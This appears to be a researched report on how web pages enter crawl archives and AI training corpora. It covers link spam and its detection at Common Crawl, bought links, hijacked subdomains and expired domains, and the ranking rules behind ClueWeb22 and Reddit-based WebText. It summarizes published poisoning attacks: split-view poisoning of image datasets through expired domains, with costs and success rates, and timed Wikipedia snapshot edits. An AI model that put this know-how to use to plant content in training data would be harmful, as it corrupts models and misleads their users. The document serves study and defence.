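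*Link Spam Alliances* supports the other half of the comparison, that PageRank is easy to inflate, but it can't settle the question alone because it doesn't examine harmonic centrality. It does suggest that the two measures differ most in how they treat links from outside the farm. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina consider "hijacked" links, which an operator obtains on outside pages such as web directories or unmoderated message boards. Such a link has the same effect on PageRank as adding a certain number of farm pages, whereas in harmonic centrality it can be worth more than any farm the operator could afford.

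The best evidence from real data comes from a Chinese regulation that required every Chinese site to link to miibeian.gov.cn, a government site. These links resemble those of an enormous link farm, since many sites link to one target regardless of its merits. Meusel and colleagues found that the domain ranked 13th by PageRank but 3,243rd by harmonic centrality. The domain seller hugedomains.com ranked 14th by PageRank but was not in the top 20 by harmonic centrality.

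The same rankings show that this resistance is limited. Place 3,243 out of 43 million is still in the top hundredth of a percent, high enough for a very large page limit. gmpg.org, which hosts a technical vocabulary that many sites reference automatically, ranked second by PageRank and ninth by harmonic centrality. Automatic links can evidently move a domain near the top of either ranking if they come from enough well-connected sites.

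Common Crawl's claim therefore holds for farms that are cut off from the rest of the web, mostly because of arithmetic. None of these works measures how much spam a crawler collects when it uses each score.

### The spam cluster of October 2017

In October 2017, only a few months after harmonic centrality began to guide the crawl, the crawler fetched 56 million pages from a single cluster of link spam, according to Nagel. These pages made up 1.5% of that month's crawl and came from 70,000 domains, an average of 800 pages each. Links on crawled pages showed that the whole cluster had 320,000 domains and 2.5 billion subdomains, nearly 8,000 per domain.

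The subdomains caused most of the burden on the crawler. It treats each one as a separate host, so it has to look up the host's network address and fetch and store its robots.txt file before it can fetch any pages. An operator can create subdomains automatically with almost no effort. Nagel was less troubled by the spam pages themselves. He writes that spam is part of the web and that it is acceptable for the data to contain some.

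If all 70,000 crawled domains in the cluster had linked to one target, they would have added 70,000 points to its H, less than 1% of what the hub in the example adds even on the cautious estimate. But the cluster didn't need a high rank to be crawled, because Common Crawl takes some pages from almost any domain it selects, however low its rank. An operator with enough domains can therefore get millions of pages archived without raising any domain's rank.

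Common Crawl responded by limiting the number of subdomains it crawls per domain and by trying to detect and block the worst clusters. The subdomain limit saves a lot of work. Under the 2022 limit of six for low-ranked domains, all 320,000 domains together would have had fewer than two million subdomains to visit. The limit does much less to reduce the number of spam pages, because each low-ranked domain could still supply up to 1,000 addresses. At that rate, 70,000 such domains could have supplied 70 million, more than the crawler collected in 2017. To keep those pages out, Common Crawl has to recognise the domains as spam.

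### How Common Crawl flags link spam

Spam clusters change too quickly for anyone to collect many labelled examples, so Nagel looked for simple rules that need almost no training data. He treated a domain as suspicious if it had low centrality but far too many outgoing links or subdomains. Once the rules have identified a few members of a cluster, the web graph helps to find the rest, because members often form a group in which every site can be reached from every other by following links.

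One version of the rule multiplies a domain's harmonic centrality rank, r, by its number of known subdomains, n. Nagel applied it to the domain graph for June to September 2021 and took the logarithm of the product. The last row of the table is a hypothetical farm domain, added for comparison.

| Domain | Rank r | Known subdomains n | log₂(r × n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring domain | 33.8 million | 993,576 | 44.93 |
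| Blogspot | 24 | 5.2 million | 26.89 |
| WordPress.com | 18 | 5.9 million | 26.67 |
| Hypothetical farm domain | 60 million | 1 | 25.84 |

The highest-scoring domain has almost a million subdomains, although hardly any well-connected site leads to it. Its score, the product of its subdomain count and its rank number, is about 270,000 times Blogspot's. Blogspot and WordPress.com have over five times as many subdomains, but their excellent ranks keep their scores low. The twelve highest-scoring domains that Nagel lists all have more than 300,000 subdomains and rank below 33 millionth place.

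The hypothetical farm domain scores lower than Blogspot. The rule catches operators who create subdomains to save money, but misses those who register many separate domains and use each one sparingly. Counting outgoing links also fails if each farm site links to only a few others. The 10,000 farm sites in the worked example, with one link each, would look like ordinary small sites under both rules.

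The search for connected groups also misses a farm if its target doesn't link back to it. Links back from the target make the farm a connected group, because every member can then reach every other through the target. Omitting those links reduces the target's PageRank considerably but doesn't affect its harmonic centrality.

The rules also can't detect a spam page on a respectable domain, since they apply to the whole domain and a good rank counts in its favour. An honest but obscure hosting company that gives each customer a subdomain could look suspicious because its domain lacks a good rank. Nagel reports that the heuristics "proved to work with little supervision", but he gives no figures for how much spam they miss or how many honest sites they flag.

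Research on search engines offers another clue to link farms, which is an unnatural number of sites with exactly the same number of links, because programs often build large farms to a single pattern. Meusel and colleagues found spikes of such sites in the 2012 graph, at about 3,000 incoming and 8,500 outgoing links per domain. The sites they sampled from the spikes were spam or belonged to domain resellers. They also found a group of British job sites, one for each town, that all linked to one another. That group had a real business behind it, so the pattern can be a reason to look closer but doesn't prove spam.

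### Starting from sites people trust

Another approach is to have people judge a few sites and then spread their judgement along the links. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, base this on the observation that good sites seldom link to bad ones. TrustRank uses the PageRank formula but changes the first term, which sets each site's starting score. PageRank gives every site the same small starting score, (1 − c)/N, while TrustRank divides the total among a set of trusted sites, called seeds, and gives all others zero.

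This removes the farm's advantage in the worked example. No trusted site leads to any of its 10,000 sites, so they have no score to pass on and the target gains nothing. A trusted site does pass on trust, which is divided among all the sites it links to.

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on 31 million sites from the search engine AltaVista's August 2003 index. They computed PageRank with every link reversed to find seeds that lead to as much of the web as possible. Spam sites ranked high on the resulting list, partly because spammers had copied an entire web directory with all its links. The researchers took the top 25,000 sites and removed those that no major directory listed, which left about 7,900. They examined the first 1,250 by hand and kept 178, all run by an identifiable institution such as a university, a government body or a company.

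They then also judged by hand a sample of 1,000 sites, weighted towards those with high PageRank. Of the 748 they could use, 135 were spam. To compare the two scores, they sorted all sites by PageRank and split them into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total PageRank. They then sorted the sites by TrustRank and split them into groups of the same sizes. Spam made up almost 20% of the second-highest PageRank group and about half of the ninth and tenth. The top five TrustRank groups contained virtually none. One of the researchers made all the judgements, which they acknowledge may have introduced bias.

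TrustRank can give honest new sites no trust. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, and TrustRank gave each of them a score of zero unless it was a seed. This mattered little for a search engine, where such sites rank low anyway, but it would matter more for Common Crawl, which aims to collect a broad sample of the web. Spammers can also gain trust by deceiving good sites into linking to them. Some publish useful material, such as copies of technical documentation, to attract those links, and hide links to their spam on the same pages.

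The same idea can help identify sites that benefit from link farms. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's measure, relative spam mass, compares a site's ordinary PageRank with the PageRank it would have if only known good sites received a starting score. A large gap means that most of the site's score comes from sites not known to be good. In the AltaVista data, the method picked out 25,000 sites, and about 95% of them were targets of very large farms. The result doesn't show how many smaller farms the method missed.

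Common Crawl publishes a program that prepares its web graphs for this kind of calculation. In December 2025, Nagel discussed it in Bertasi (2025), *Page Rank in 2025*, a mailing-list thread started by a developer looking for expired domains worth buying. Nagel had run into problems with both TrustRank and its counterpart, Anti-TrustRank, which starts from known spam sites and spreads distrust to the sites that link to them. He wrote that both need very clean starting lists, which are hard to get. Spam sites disappear so quickly that a list that worked one month no longer works the next. Large, reputable domains are more stable, but they may link to spam and so pass some of their trust to it.

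## Bought links, expired domains and hijacked sites

A single link from a well-connected site raises a domain's rank at Common Crawl more than thousands of links from an isolated link farm. Newspapers and universities rarely link to a new site on request, but sellers place links on blogs they control. Speculators buy lapsed domains that other sites still link to, and some operators take over neglected parts of large organisations' websites. Most research on these practices measures their effect on search engines, so the results may not apply to a crawl archive.

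### The link trade

For *Purchased Fame* (2019), Van Goethem, Miramirkhani and colleagues studied the trade by ordering links from sellers. They found two kinds of product. Some sellers add links to other people's websites, for example by leaving comments or registering fake user profiles with a link in the biography. Others run a private blog network, a group of blogs that one operator controls but makes look independent. For each customer, the operator publishes a post of several hundred words on a related subject, with the customer's link in the text.

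Operators of private blog networks prefer domains that already have links from unrelated sites, because search engines treat those domains as reputable. The old links also connect the blogs to the rest of the web, so a link from one of them does more to get a page into Common Crawl than a link from an isolated link farm.

Links can be very cheap. *Characterizing Key Stakeholders in an Online Black-Hat Marketplace* (Farooqi, Ikram et al., 2015) analyzed the public listings of one large marketplace, collected in February 2015. The marketplace offered 39,520 services, at least four in five of them for $20 or less. Multiplying each price by the number of buyer ratings gave a minimum revenue of $1.35 million since the site opened in 2011. About $591,000 of that came from search manipulation, and much of the rest came from fake followers, likes and video views. The highest-earning service among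 the leading sellers supplied backlinks for $29 and had 1,364 recorded sales.

Van Goethem and colleagues also looked for the networks behind the links. They started from 50 blogs known to sell links, listed the sites those blogs linked to, and then looked for other sites that linked to the same ones. They labelled a first batch by hand and trained a classifier on page structure and link patterns. The classifier marked 3,552 of 52,777 candidate sites as network blogs. When they checked a tenth of the results by hand, they found only six sites wrongly marked as network blogs.

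The typical blog in these networks linked to 112 different domains, compared with 21 for other sites in the sample. The difference is statistically clear, but 112 is far too few to trigger Nagel's rules for flagging link spam. The largest cluster of blogs that shared customers had 540 members. Van Goethem and colleagues estimated that two sellers took in roughly $110,000 and $172,000 a month, assuming that each newly linked domain was a customer who had paid the lowest advertised price.

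Some clients keep buying placements for years. *GEOHunter* (2026) maps a network that places articles for paying clients to influence AI answers. Among 111 niche clients with at least fifty placements each, the median time between the first placement and the last was 862 days.

A site can also gain spam links without any sign that its owner ordered them. *User First Intelligence* (2026) tracked the links to one section of a website. The number of linking domains rose from 19 on 1 September to 913 on 11 October as automated networks added links, almost all from .info, .asia and .xyz domains. The most common link texts advertised link sellers, which suggests that the sellers were promoting themselves. The section held 15,830 positions in search results before the surge, so these links can't explain its earlier success. A second commercial index listed only 80 linking domains for the same section.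 Crawlers evidently differ widely in how many of these links they find or keep, and the share that reaches Common Crawl is unknown.

### What twelve orders achieved

Van Goethem and colleagues registered 12 expired domains and restored an old version of each website from the Internet Archive. They left the sites untouched for at least four months, so that the change of owner would not distort the results, and then ordered one link service for each, at a total cost of $427. Citation Flow, in the last column below, is a score from 0 to 100 for the strength of a site's links, calculated by Majestic, a company that indexes links.

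| Price per order | Links the seller reported | Main source of the links | Change in Citation Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 26 to 74 | Fake user profiles | No apparent gain |
| $24 to $30 | 5 | Private blog networks | No apparent gain |
| $59 to $86 | 7 to 281, where reported | Private blog networks, plus one mixed package | A gain, temporary in all but one case |

The gains lasted less than two months, and then the scores fell below their starting values. On Google, none of the four most expensive orders appeared to improve a site's ranking, and two of those sites dropped in the results. On Bing, four sites moved from outside the top 50 to first place. The order for one of them cost $6, so price was a poor guide to success.

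The experiment had only one site per order and no untreated sites for comparison, and Van Goethem and colleagues say the sample is too small for firm conclusions about bought links in general. Still, the same links to the same site produced different results on Google and Bing, so a poor result on Google doesn't rule out an effect at Common Crawl.

### A bought place in a link ranking

No published experiment appears to have bought links and then measured whether Common Crawl captured more pages. In the closest experiment, reported in *TRANCO* (2018), Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues tried to buy a place in the Majestic Million, a daily list of the million websites with the most widely spread backlinks. They were interested in security, because researchers use lists of top sites as samples of the web and at least one filtering service treated every site on Majestic's list as safe.

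Majestic ranks a site by the number of subnets (blocks of 256 neighbouring internet addresses) that link to it, so a hundred linking sites on one server count once. The quality of the linking site makes no difference. Le Pochat and colleagues could therefore buy the cheapest links available, starting at 25 cents, as long as each came from a new subnet. They used a seller that places links only on its own sites, to avoid involving site owners who didn't know about the experiment.

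In an early draft of the paper, the test domain narrowly missed Majestic's top million. After a month and a half, Majestic had found 1,214 of the bought links, on 406 domains in 343 subnets, but the last place on the list required 372 subnets on 31 May 2018. In the final paper, the researchers bought links for two and a half months at a cost of $500, and the domain entered the top million. It stayed there for more than two months after they stopped paying and the links disappeared, because Majestic keeps counting a link for up to 120 days after finding it.

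The paper's text doesn't state the best rank the bought links achieved. For comparison, in another test the researchers exploited a weakness in certain wikis and other sites to get free links from 599 subnets, which ranked a domain about 550,000th.

Le Pochat and colleagues rated buying links to manipulate a site ranking as high in cost, effort and time. The other rankings they tested were easier to manipulate. One forged page visit was enough to enter the top million of Alexa, which ranked sites by traffic.

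Part of the result probably carries over to Common Crawl. Each web graph covers three crawls, so a link that the crawler archives once should count in three successive graphs, even if the seller removes it the next day. That period is close to Majestic's 120 days.

Majestic gives roughly equal credit for each new subnet that links to a site, so a buyer needs links from hundreds of subnets, but at Common Crawl one good link can supply most of the score. If one of the 406 domains was as well connected as an average site, its link alone may have raised the test domain's Common Crawl rank nearly as much as the whole purchase did.

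A buyer would also have less control over whether Common Crawl found the link. Majestic lets subscribers submit the addresses of pages that contain their links, but Common Crawl would have to find the seller's page during its normal crawl, and it takes only about 64 pages from an average domain. It could easily miss a link in an old post on a blog with thousands of posts.

An experiment on Common Crawl itself would be fairly simple. Researchers could publish similar sites on new domains, buy links to half of them, and look up all of them in Common Crawl's public index over several months. The other half would serve as a comparison, since many small sites enter the archive without paid links.

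### Links from abandoned subdomains

Some operators get links from respected domains by taking over parts of them. Suppose a university points a conference subdomain to a website at a cloud provider. After the conference, the university cancels the cloud service but forgets to delete the subdomain's DNS record. If the provider lets a new customer claim the old service name, that customer controls what visitors see at the subdomain.

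Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues (2024), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks*, followed such addresses for three years from January 2020, as their list grew from 1.5 million cloud-hosted names to 3.1 million. They compared repeated copies of each site's home page and sitemap, and looked for the same suspicious changes on unrelated domains. They found 20,904 hijacks. The victims included 31% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. They also found 264 hijacked university subdomains.

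Frieß and colleagues found that 75% of the abuse was search manipulation, much of it for Indonesian gambling sites. Earlier researchers had expected hijackers to spread malware or steal login data. Most of the search manipulation used doorway pages, which rank for particular searches and send visitors to another site. Some hijackers also built private link networks, in which pages on hijacked subdomains linked to one another to exploit the parent domains' reputations.

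Links from hijacked university subdomains could be especially valuable for getting pages into Common Crawl. Common Crawl ranks whole domains, so a link from a forgotten conference subdomain counts as a link from the university. Ordinary link sellers can rarely offer such well-placed links.

Hijackers can also publish planted pages on the subdomain itself. Those in the study uploaded an average of 31,810 pages per site, and 144,349 on the largest. A hijacked subdomain shares its parent's page limit at Common Crawl. On a top-ranked domain, even the largest site in the study would have fit within the 2022 limit of 150,000 addresses per host. About two-fifths of the hijacked names belonged to domains in Tranco, Le Pochat and colleagues' combined ranking of popular sites.

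Frieß and colleagues did not check how many of the pages Common Crawl archived. Many hijacks ended within 15 days, but over a third lasted more than 65 days, long enough for about two monthly crawls. Security companies were slow to notice the hijacks. VirusTotal, a scanning service that collects results from security vendors, showed warnings for only 135 of the hijacked domains.

### Expired domains

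Buying an expired domain is the legal way to acquire links that point to someone else's site. When an owner stops paying the registration fee, the domain eventually becomes available to others, but the links to it from other websites remain. A local newspaper may keep linking to a dissolved cycling club for years, and whoever registers the club's old domain receives those links.

Someone who buys an expired domain should inherit much of its standing in Common Crawl. The web graph also includes domains that the crawler hasn't fetched, so a dead domain can keep its rank until the sites linking to it remove their links or drop out of the crawl themselves. The addresses of its individual pages should also stay in the crawler's database while the crawler continues to find links to them. A buyer who puts new text at those addresses could benefit from both the rank and the stored addresses. This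 follows from Nagel's description of the system, but nobody appears to have tested it.

In *The Hidden Authority Signal*, Yesilyurt (2026), a search marketing consultant, reports checking expired domains against Common Crawl's published ranks and finding a few with "decent" positions. Yesilyurt kept those domains and was experimenting with them in January 2026, but the article gives neither their ranks nor any results.

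The supply of good expired domains is limited. Le Pochat and colleagues considered buying domains that were already in the popularity rankings but concluded that this would cost too much at scale. Specialist companies register most of the valuable names soon after they expire, and popular names held for resale could cost more than $1,000. For one site, however, $1,000 might be a reasonable price for links that are otherwise hard to get.

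Trust in a domain name can also carry over to a new owner in systems other than web links. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) examines systems that use domain names to establish identity, including software package registries and web security certificates. It uses registration histories to find names under which someone published again after the owner changed.

### Buying addresses that a dataset already lists

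Buying an expired domain is a much more certain way to get content into some image datasets than into Common Crawl. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines image datasets that are published as lists of web addresses, each with a caption or a name. Every user downloads the images from the original websites. If a domain on the list has expired, a new owner can serve a different image at the listed address to everyone who downloads the dataset after that. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the later user see different data.

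They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups, made from two data centres in May and August 2022, failed to find it. They then checked which of those domains a registrar was offering for sale, and sorted those for sale by the number of listed images per dollar.

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | Share on expired domains | Minimum share available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
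| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |

For $60 a year, a buyer of expired domains could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). Older datasets generally have more expired domains, but new ones can also be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release a buyer could already have gained control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

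The attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains, so Carlini and colleagues measured how often people still downloaded them. They bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests those domains received. To exclude ordinary crawlers, they counted a visitor as downloading the dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests. In six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their server returned an error for every request, so they didn't alter anybody's data.

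The researchers also tested whether replacing images alone could change a model, since someone who buys a domain can't edit the dataset's captions. They selected captions in LAION-400M whose images were on domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total, then replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy. In 60% of trials, the trained model misclassified a chosen image into the category the researchers had picked.

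Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the attack. They searched two of the datasets for domains that had both changed owners and begun to serve different images. The only match belonged to a speculator whose server answered every image request with an advertisement.

A dataset's publisher can prevent the attack by including a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The publishers of six of the datasets added hashes after the researchers contacted them. However, checking hashes also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 2.9 million Conceptual Captions images that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals.

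Unlike these datasets, Common Crawl distributes the pages themselves, so someone who later buys a domain can't change the copies already in the archive. A developer who trains on a 2021 release gets the cycling club's pages, whoever owns the domain now. The buyer's new pages can only get in through future crawls, which may not fetch them. With an image dataset, the buyer knows exactly which addresses users will request, and link rank doesn't affect those requests.

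The two kinds of buyer also look for different qualities in a domain. Link buyers compete for names with good backlinks. A name that once hosted thousands of listed photographs may have few links and be worth little to them, which probably helps explain why $60 was enough.

Hashes can't solve the problem for Common Crawl. Carlini and colleagues point out that a web page has no trusted original to compare it with, and that an honest owner may change it as much as they like. A new owner's first page looks like an ordinary update to the crawler.

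The same paper describes a second attack, on Wikipedia, that doesn't require buying anything. Wikipedia regularly publishes snapshots of its articles, and a harmful edit captured in a snapshot stays there even if a volunteer reverts it on the site minutes later. The researchers could use the times of past edits to predict when the snapshot program would reach a given article, usually to within half an hour. Without making any edits themselves, they estimated that well-timed edits could have entered the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles, assuming that Wikipedia didn't block the accounts or limit their edits.

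### Search engines' rules and their effect

Google's ban on buying and selling links covers most of the trade that Van Goethem and colleagues describe. Google also forbids doorway pages, the most common technique on the hijacked subdomains. Its rule on expired domains, introduced in March 2024, depends on how the buyer uses the domain. Google (2024) gives the example of a former medical site whose new owner fills it with poor casino content, hoping to profit from the site's old reputation. Buying an expired domain for a genuine new website is allowed.

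Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) applies similar reasoning to material that outsiders place on an established site. Moving the offending pages to another established site may also violate the policy, while moving them to a new domain with no reputation is much less likely to cause a problem. To have a penalty lifted, the site owner must also ask Google to reconsider it.

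Enforcement has hurt individual networks without ending the trade. According to Van Goethem and colleagues, Google uncovered a large private blog network in 2013 and penalised both its sites and its customers. Google acted against such networks again in 2014, but Van Goethem and colleagues still found 3,552 blogs in data from September 2017. Search Engine Watch's *How featured snippets can be manipulated by private blog networks* claims that tens of thousands of such networks would remain even if Google had removed 90% of them, but this is weaker evidence because it is a marketer's guess.

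Google's March 2024 rules led to another wave of penalties. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, reported many "manual actions" (penalties that Google's staff impose after a review) and later reported that penalised sites were not recovering. Neither report measures how much of the link trade survived.

A Google penalty can affect the crawl only indirectly. Once customers stop paying for links on a penalised blog, the operator may abandon it, and the links then disappear. But a new owner can buy the expired domain and start selling links again.

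### Marketers and Common Crawl's ranks

Link sellers have mostly worked for customers who wanted to rank on Google. Some search marketers now also look at the ranks that Common Crawl publishes with its web graphs. Yesilyurt built a free tool that shows the harmonic centrality and PageRank positions of about 18 million domains over five periods from 2023 to 2025. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026), a post on Common Crawl's blog, reports that marketers use the data to compare themselves with competitors, track the results of their link building and choose which sites to seek links from. Burns works for Common Crawl and also in search marketing at a software company.

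According to Burns, marketers reason that Common Crawl visits domains with high harmonic centrality more often, so these domains appear in more archives and make up more of the training data. The claim about visits agrees with Nagel's account of the crawler. The claim about training data is weaker, because deduplication removes repeated captures of an unchanged page. A better rank could still help a large site get more different pages into the archive.

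Marketers' evidence for an effect on AI answers is weaker still. Burns cites a marketing agency's preliminary figures, in which AI systems cite the first result on Google 46% to 48% of the time and the tenth about 20% of the time. Those figures concern search rank, and live retrieval can explain them without any influence from training data. Yesilyurt calls Common Crawl rank "one of the cleaner predictors" of AI citations, but also lists as unknown whether the ranks predict anything independently.

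The top-ranked sites also show that the ranking has little to do with the quality of a site's text. In the graph for October to December 2025, googletagmanager.com, which serves code that websites embed to manage tracking, ranked fifth by harmonic centrality. Wikipedia ranked 14th, behind gmpg.org, the technical vocabulary site that had already reached ninth place in 2012 because of automatic links.

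If customers start paying for a better Common Crawl rank, sellers will have reason to change what they offer. Burns already advises that one link from a site deep in the web's core could help more than dozens from isolated sites.

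## Where search rank, votes or text quality decide what is collected

Common Crawl used to choose pages by the search engine blekko's rankings, but it now uses its own web graph. Ranking first on Google therefore doesn't directly help a page get crawled, though it can help indirectly because some of the people who find the page may link to it.

Other collectors choose pages by predicted clicks, votes or text quality. Buying links may not get a page into their collections, but search manipulation that has no effect on Common Crawl might.

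### A sample from a search engine

In *ClueWeb22* (2022), Overwijk, Xiong and colleagues describe a research collection of 10 billion pages drawn from a commercial search engine's index around February 2022. They don't name the search engine, but three of the five authors worked at Microsoft, which owns Bing.

Overwijk and colleagues chose pages with a model that the search engine already used and had trained on its users' clicks. The model predicts how likely a page is to receive a "satisfied click" from any user for any query, based on the links to the page, its domain, text, structure and other signals. They used these predictions to sort the pages into four groups, from the most popular to those that hardly anyone visits. After applying spam and adult filters, they took 200 million pages from the top group, 1.8 billion from the second and 8 billion from the third. They left out the last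 group, which contained most of the pages the search engine had discovered, because the pages they checked from it by hand were poor.

The bicycle-brake guide's author would have had to move it out of that last group to get it into ClueWeb22. Ordinary search optimisation might have done this, since it targets many of the same signals. But ranking first for a phrase that nobody searches for would have helped little, because the model estimates clicks across all queries. Even a page in the third group needed luck to be included, since the sample from each group was random.

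The model scores individual pages, whereas Common Crawl's limits depend on the whole domain's rank. For example, Wikipedia articles such as the one on the Chevrolet Corvette were mostly in the top group, while its templates and discussion pages for editors were mostly in the third. A page planted on a respected domain would therefore benefit from the domain's reputation, but would itself still need some prospect of being clicked.

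Overwijk and colleagues compared their collection, ClueWeb22, with two Common Crawl releases from the summer of 2022. About 74% of the domains in the July release were also in ClueWeb22, but only 14% of the pages were. The 20 largest domains supplied about 13% of ClueWeb22 and about 2.5% of each Common Crawl release. Popular sites such as YouTube take up much more of a collection based on clicks, so a planted text may be more likely to be collected if it is on a large platform than if it is on its own site. Site owners also have more reason to admit a search engine's crawler, because the search engine brings them visitors. Overwijk and colleagues found that many of Common Crawl's requests to sites such as Twitter and Pinterest had failed.

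Link rank and popularity are only loosely related. Overwijk and colleagues, citing a 2021 talk by Nagel, report an overlap of about 33% between Common Crawl's domain ranking and estimates of web traffic.

Hidden text, an old trick for raising search rank, is also easier to detect in ClueWeb22 than in Common Crawl. The search engine opened each page in a browser and recorded where every piece of text appeared, which makes it possible to label text that a visitor couldn't see. Common Crawl stores the page's code, and Overwijk and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to identify hidden text from code alone.

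ClueWeb22, which is licensed to researchers, is a single snapshot, so nobody can add a page to it now. It matters here mainly as an example of how a company with a search engine can choose training data. Overwijk and colleagues note that Google had by then trained several of its language models on pages it sampled from its own web collection using a learned quality score.

### Votes on Reddit

OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose the web pages for training GPT-2, its 2019 language model. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues say they considered Common Crawl but found too much unintelligible text in it. They wanted pages that people had already selected, but checking a whole crawl by hand would have cost too much, so they collected every page linked from a Reddit post with at least 3 karma, Reddit's score for votes. They treated the votes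 as a sign that other users had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny".

This produced 45 million links. The researchers removed duplicates, Wikipedia pages, links from after December 2017 and some unsuitable text. The resulting collection, called WebText, had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

An attacker would have needed a Reddit post with three points of karma, which anyone who controlled several accounts could easily get. Sellers already offered fake likes and followers. The rank of the linked domain didn't matter, so the brake guide could have qualified on the day its author registered the domain. Search rank could have helped only if someone found the page through a search and then posted it.

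The attacker would also have needed to know the rule in time, but OpenAI published it after collecting the data, so manipulation aimed at WebText itself is unlikely. Later collections were more exposed because they copied a published rule. OpenAI never released WebText, and OpenWebText2's *WebText Background* describes how Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen built an open version with 8,013,769 documents. OpenWebText2 is larger, with 17.1 million documents from links that were posted between 2005 and April 2020 and had a combined Reddit score of at least 3. For more than a year before that cut-off, anyone who had read the GPT-2 paper could have posted links to get pages into such a collection, but no one appears to have checked whether anybody did.

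### Google's own web data

Google has both a search engine and language models, so it could in principle train its models on whatever it has indexed. Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, gave some evidence about this at the 2025 remedies hearings in the US government's antitrust case against Google. A government lawyer asked whether Google's search organisation could train the Gemini model on data that publishers had withheld by opting out of AI training, and Collins answered, "Correct — for use in search", according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Deccan Herald. The opt-out applied only to DeepMind's own work.

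Collins's answer establishes what the search organisation may use, but not how Google picks pages or whether a page ranked tenth is more likely to be picked than one ranked thousandth.

The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) lists "Google Common Corpus" among its abbreviations, which confirms that a collection of that name exists. Haynes, a search consultant who summarised the court's documents, writes that most of the training data for Google's AI comes from it. If Google fills this corpus from its search index, an attacker first has to get pages into the index and keep them there. A Google penalty for link spam might therefore affect training too, but this is a guess because the rules for the corpus aren't public.

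The Decoder reports on another exhibit, an internal Google document from the summer of 2024. It listed 160 billion tokens intended for training, and Google removed 80 billion of them because the publishers had opted out. The 160 billion tokens are less than 3% of the 5.9 trillion in Olmo 3's main training stage, so the document probably covers only part of Gemini's data.

The removals could help an attacker, who has no reason to opt out. Removing half of a collection doubles the share of any planted pages left in it, for example from one token in a million to two.

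OpenAI also wants a search index. In its closing slides, the Department of Justice quotes Nick Turley, the head of product for ChatGPT, on building a "high-quality index" that could serve the product over time. Turley was talking about finding current information for users, so the quotation is evidence about retrieval, not training.

### Letting a quality score steer the crawler

Developers often discard crawled pages because a classifier gives the text a low score. Yu, Liu and Xiong proposed using such a classifier during the crawl, to decide which pages the crawler visits next. Their paper, *CRAW4LLM* (2025), tests the idea on 900 million English pages from ClueWeb22. The links between these pages are already known, so the researchers could simulate a crawl without visiting any websites.

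The simulated crawler started from 10,000 random pages. It looked up every page they linked to and scored the text with the classifier from DCLM, an open training corpus. It then took the 10,000 highest-scoring pages, followed their links, scored the new pages and repeated this until it had 20 million pages. For comparison, the researchers ran one crawler that chose pages at random and another that preferred pages with many incoming links. They trained a small language model (411 million parameters) on the pages from each crawl and gave all the models the same 23 tests.

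The table shows each model's score as a percentage of the score of a model trained on pages from the best-rated tenth of the whole collection.

| How the crawler chose pages | 20 million crawled, all used | 40 million crawled, better half used |
|---|---|---|
| By text quality | 95.3% | not tested |
| At random | 78.1% | 87.7% |
| By number of incoming links | 69.5% | 83.3% |

Choosing pages by links did worse than choosing them at random. Yu and colleagues estimate that the link-based crawler would have to collect 96 million pages to match the quality-based one, which needed only 21% as many. The difference would be smaller on a real crawl, because the quality-based crawler has to fetch a page before it can score it. Counting every page it scored raises the 21% to 48%.

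The result is also limited evidence about Common Crawl, because the simulation counted links to individual pages, while Common Crawl ranks whole domains by harmonic centrality.

### Common Crawl's test of its own method

In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (October 2026), Ostendorff, a researcher at the Common Crawl Foundation, tests harmonic centrality and asks whether Common Crawl spends its effort on the hosts with the most useful text. The study defines "quality" as a classifier's prediction that a text will be useful for training, so a well-written falsehood can score high.

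In the first part of the study, Ostendorff used ten classifiers to score 3.01 million pages on 532,628 hosts from an early 2024 crawl. Roughly half of the variation in scores was between hosts, and the rest was between pages on the same host. A page's host therefore partly predicts its score.

Ostendorff then simulated crawls that could fetch only a tenth of these pages. A crawl that visited hosts in order of harmonic centrality collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as one that visited them in random order, depending on the classifier. An ideal crawl, with each host's quality known in advance, would have collected 4.0 to 8.0 times as many.

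The poor result is partly due to how a classifier treats foreign languages. The DCLM classifier, which was trained on English, gave the typical non-English host a score of 0.29 and the typical English host 0.0005. Across all hosts, its scores fell slightly as centrality rose, but among English hosts alone they rose slightly.

The next simulation varied how many pages the crawler took from each host. The crawler first fetched three pages per host, scored them, and then crawled the best-scoring hosts fully. When it could fetch only a small share of the pages, it collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as a crawler that went to the same depth on every host. This ratio fell to 1.7 as the number of pages it could fetch grew. Fully crawling the most central hosts was hardly better than crawling every host to the same depth.

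The quality of three pages from a host roughly predicts the quality of its other pages, with a correlation of 0.53, where 1 would be perfect prediction. With five pages, the correlation rose to 0.57.

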